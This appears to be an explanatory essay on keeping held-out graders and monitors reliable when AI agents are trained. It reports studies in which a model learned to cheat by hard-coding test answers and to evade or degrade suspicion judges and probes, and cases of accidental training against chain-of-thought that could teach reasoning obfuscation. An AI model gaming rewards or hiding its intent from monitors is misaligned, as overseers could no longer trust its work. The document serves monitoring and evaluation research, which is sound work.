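Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the accident mentioned earlier, in which Anthropic trained on its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6.

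OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes how the company used a new automated scan to find training runs in which graders had seen the model's reasoning. The scan found some for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI measured how well a monitor could still detect misbehaviour from these models' reasoning and found no clear decline.

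That result is reassuring only about large effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* points out that a model might have mentioned a harmful aim in 0.1% of the affected runs and learned to stop mentioning it, without changing the overall measurement. Redwood Research considers this unlikely and mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. It also suggests that two other influences could easily matter more than the accidental grading. One is training on the outputs of earlier models, which may pass on their flaws. The other is spillover, where rewarding a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, even when no grader reads that reasoning.

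### Evaded and degraded graders

A held-out grader can fail in two ways that need different repairs. Suppose it gives each output a suspicion score, and the retailer blocks any output that scores above a cut-off. The agent evades the grader if its wrong work now scores below the old cut-off. Training degrades the grader if the scores of wrong and correct work move closer together, so that no cut-off separates them as well as before.

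The separation has a standard measure, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), from the theory of signal detection:

d' = (average score of wrong work − average score of correct work) / standard deviation

At d' = 0, the grader can't distinguish the two. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, d' converts directly to AUROC, and a d' of 1.25 corresponds to about 0.81. The table uses invented scores with a standard deviation of 1 and an old cut-off of 5.5.

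| Grader | Average, correct work | Average, wrong work | d' | Wrong work caught at the old cut-off | Correct work blocked at the old cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 7 | 3 | 93% | 7% |
| Evaded only | 2 | 5 | 3 | 31% | 0.02% |
| Degraded only | 6 | 7 | 1 | 93% | 69% |

Lowering the cut-off to 3.5 fully repairs the evaded grader. If the retailer weighs both kinds of error equally, the best cut-off for the degraded grader is 6.5, which catches 69% of wrong work and blocks 31% of correct work.

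### The Aether experiment

In July 2026, Aether Research, an AI safety group, measured both kinds of failure. It trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on short programming tasks, each scored by a single visible test. The model could pass by hard-coding the expected answer, which counted as cheating. The model earned 1 point for passing the test, minus a penalty proportional to one grader's suspicion score between 0 and 1. The penalty had full weight in many runs, and in others it had half weight or rose gradually from zero.

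The team used six graders. Claude Haiku 3 was the weak judge, with an AUROC of 0.9 on example solutions before training, and DeepSeek-chat was the strong one, with 0.99. Each judge came in two versions, one that read only the model's output and one that also read its reasoning. The other two were probes for deception or cheating, one of which was trained on honest and cheating solutions to these same problems.

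In each run with a penalty, the team trained against one grader and measured the other five. The probes read the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Any decline in a probe must therefore come from changes in the text, not from changes inside the trained model.

The researchers also trained the model with no penalty. Most graders still got slightly worse, perhaps because the model's work changed as it cheated more. The table gives the average changes in d' after subtracting that decline.

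| Grader used in training | Effect on the held-out graders |
|---|---|
| Strong judge | Most seemed to get better at separating cheating from honest work |
| Weak judge | The probes seemed to get worse |
| Probe | All the judges got clearly worse, perhaps more so than the other probe |

The results for evasion were different. The model hardly ever fooled the strong judge. When it learned to fool one version of the weak judge, the other version usually gave its cheating lower suspicion scores too. Training against judges also slightly lowered the probes' scores. Training against probes lowered the judges' scores less often, and that effect was less certain. The held-out graders seemed more likely to be evaded than to degrade, so new cut-offs could restore much of their value.

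A grader can get worse at telling cheating from honest work even while it still rates the cheating as suspicious. This happened in one run, where the team trained the model against the weak judge that read both reasoning and output. The strong judge that read the same material fell from a d' of 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. With bell-shaped scores and a balanced cut-off, that would raise its error rate from about 3% to 27%. It now rated honest solutions as more suspicious too, because the model had come to write honest and cheating solutions in a similar way. The weak judges and the probes could no longer separate the two. A retailer whose gate declined like the strong judge would see more blocked refunds before it saw more wrong payments.

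In the rare cases where the model slightly lowered the strong judge's suspicion score, the weak judges' scores fell by at least as much. The researchers caution that they are extrapolating from small changes, such as a drop from 1.0 to 0.9.

The team also acknowledges that it used one model and one task, with a few dozen runs in all, and that many of the error bars are wide. The averages include only runs in which cheating exceeded 10% at some point, so they describe what happens once cheating takes hold. The team can't explain why the grader used in training sometimes declined less than the others, and it isn't sure that d' is the best measure. I would trust the finding that spillover can happen much more than any single entry in the table.

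### Related evidence

The task and the probe method came from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, an earlier 2026 study of training against probes. That study found that a model's internal activity can drift during training until a probe no longer reads it correctly, whether or not training included a penalty from the probe. A held-out probe that reads the trained model directly can therefore fail without any spillover from another grader.

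Contrary to that earlier study, Wong and colleagues found in November 2026 that an ordinary penalty can also teach a model to shift its internal activity. They trained a probe on outputs from three runs and used it in seven new ones. The probe kept cheating down, yet its scores drifted by an average of 0.32 on a 0-to-1 scale. The result shows that a lack of visible cheating doesn't prove that a grader is still reliable, though it isn't a case of spillover because this probe was part of the reward.

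Aether's results suggest that a strong training grader may protect the gate better than a weak one, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* supports this. The paper checked its training judges against a separate panel of three frontier models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited rubric points that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting an answer that met only part of a criterion, in nearly the same proportions. It seems that a better judge makes fewer of these mistakes but still makes some of every kind.

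This complicates the choice of which grader to reserve. A retailer that keeps its best grader for the gate and trains its agent on a weaker one may make the gate less reliable than if it had trained on a good one.

### What a reusable holdout guarantees

Statisticians have studied a related problem, which is how often an analyst can consult the same held-out data before the answers become misleading. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a method called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can consult the holdout only through a program, which handles each question in three steps:

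1. It computes the average the analyst asks for, such as a new model's accuracy, on both the training data and the holdout.
2. If the two averages are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the holdout agrees.
3. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

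Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true population average, even if the analyst bases each question on earlier answers. The guarantee holds until the training data have been misleading on as many questions as the budget allows. It also requires the data to be independent samples from one fixed population.

With the theorem's constants, the proven version needs about 14 million holdout cases to answer 100 questions within 10 percentage points, with a 5% chance of any failure and a budget of 10. If the analyst had fixed the 100 questions in advance, about 415 cases would be enough. Raising the number of questions to 10,000 would increase the 14 million by only about 50%. These are worst-case figures, so the method may work with far fewer cases in practice.

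Revealing less about the holdout also helps keep the grader reliable. Choosing one of eight agents by a held-out score reveals only three bits about the holdout. By Dwork and colleagues' argument, this raises the chance of being misled by an unrepresentative sample at most eightfold. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) similarly describes a holdout that returns only yes or no.

None of this protects the retailer from a grader with a blind spot. Thresholdout protects against unlucky samples, but a blind spot remains however large the sample is. If the retailer asks how often a new agent's refunds pass the gate, Thresholdout guarantees a figure close to the pass rate over all such requests, which includes any refunds the gate passes because it accepts customers' false stories. In the earlier example of training gone wrong, the method could correctly confirm a pass rate of 90% even though one in ten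 of the passed refunds was wrong.

The method would be more useful if the retailer compared each agent's refunds with amounts that employees have settled. The average the method estimates would then be the share of correct refunds, provided the employees were right and customers' requests haven't changed.

### Checking that separation holds

The most direct check is to repeat the audit of accepted work for each new agent, with fresh labels from employees who can't see the gate's scores. To compute d', the retailer also needs labels and scores for some blocked work.

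A second model judge can't replace these labels. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares its training judge with a stronger judge from another model family every 20 steps and treats a widening gap as a sign of gaming. As the paper notes, a fixed bias in either judge can't create or hide the widening. But if spillover makes both judges more lenient together, the gap can stay narrow while the work gets worse.

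The examples in a judge's prompt can also bias its decisions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that when most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, by 29.5 percentage points on one dataset. An equal skew towards rejections had no such effect. A retailer that adds recent successes to the judge's prompt could therefore make its gate more lenient without changing the agent. The paper advises balancing the examples and comparing the judge's decisions with people's on each new kind of data.

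Planted errors test whether the gate still catches mistakes the retailer knows about. The errors have to go into the new agent's own work, for example by changing the amount in a correct refund, because an unchanged gate will score last year's test cases much as it did before, even if the agent has changed.

The retailer should also plant several kinds of error. *BAITBENCH* (2026) hid shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had a Claude judge and a GPT judge decide whether agents had exploited them. On runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the judges agreed in 98% of cases for two kinds of shortcut but only 85% for a third. For the third kind, the GPT judge flagged 22 of 60 runs and the Claude judge flagged 15. Planted errors can't cover a type of error that only the new agent makes, so the human labels remain necessary.

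After each model update, the retailer should compute d' again and set a new cut-off from the fresh labels. The new cut-off is enough if d' is steady, but if d' has fallen, the retailer needs a better grader or more checks by employees. Developers who rely on monitoring a model's reasoning can repeat a similar measurement with the datasets and code that Guan, Wang and colleagues released in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

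Graders seem to become less reliable gradually, so measuring reliability during training would catch a decline earlier than a single test at the end. But if the retailer keeps adjusting the training until the gate's results improve, it is again using the gate to select the agent. The retailer can limit this by deciding in advance which result will stop the run.

Finally, the retailer needs records of who used each verdict and for what purpose, such as rewarding the agent, fine-tuning it, providing examples in prompts or choosing between versions. *we need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that outside reviewers should examine intermediate versions, reward signals, training data and the developer's response to warning signs, as well as the finished model.

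Records can be wrong, so somebody should also test the training system itself. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random inputs to the reward function. If a fault affects 8% of inputs, as in Anthropic's case, the chance of seeing it is more than 99.9%, but for a fault that affects one in 10,000 it is about 1%. An automated test can cover many more cases. Redwood proposes one that changes only the model's reasoning in recorded runs and checks whether the reward changes. The retailer can test its gate in a similar way by reversing the verdicts in a copy of its logs and running the training pipeline on that copy. If any reward changes, or a different set of cases enters the training data, the gate is not held out.
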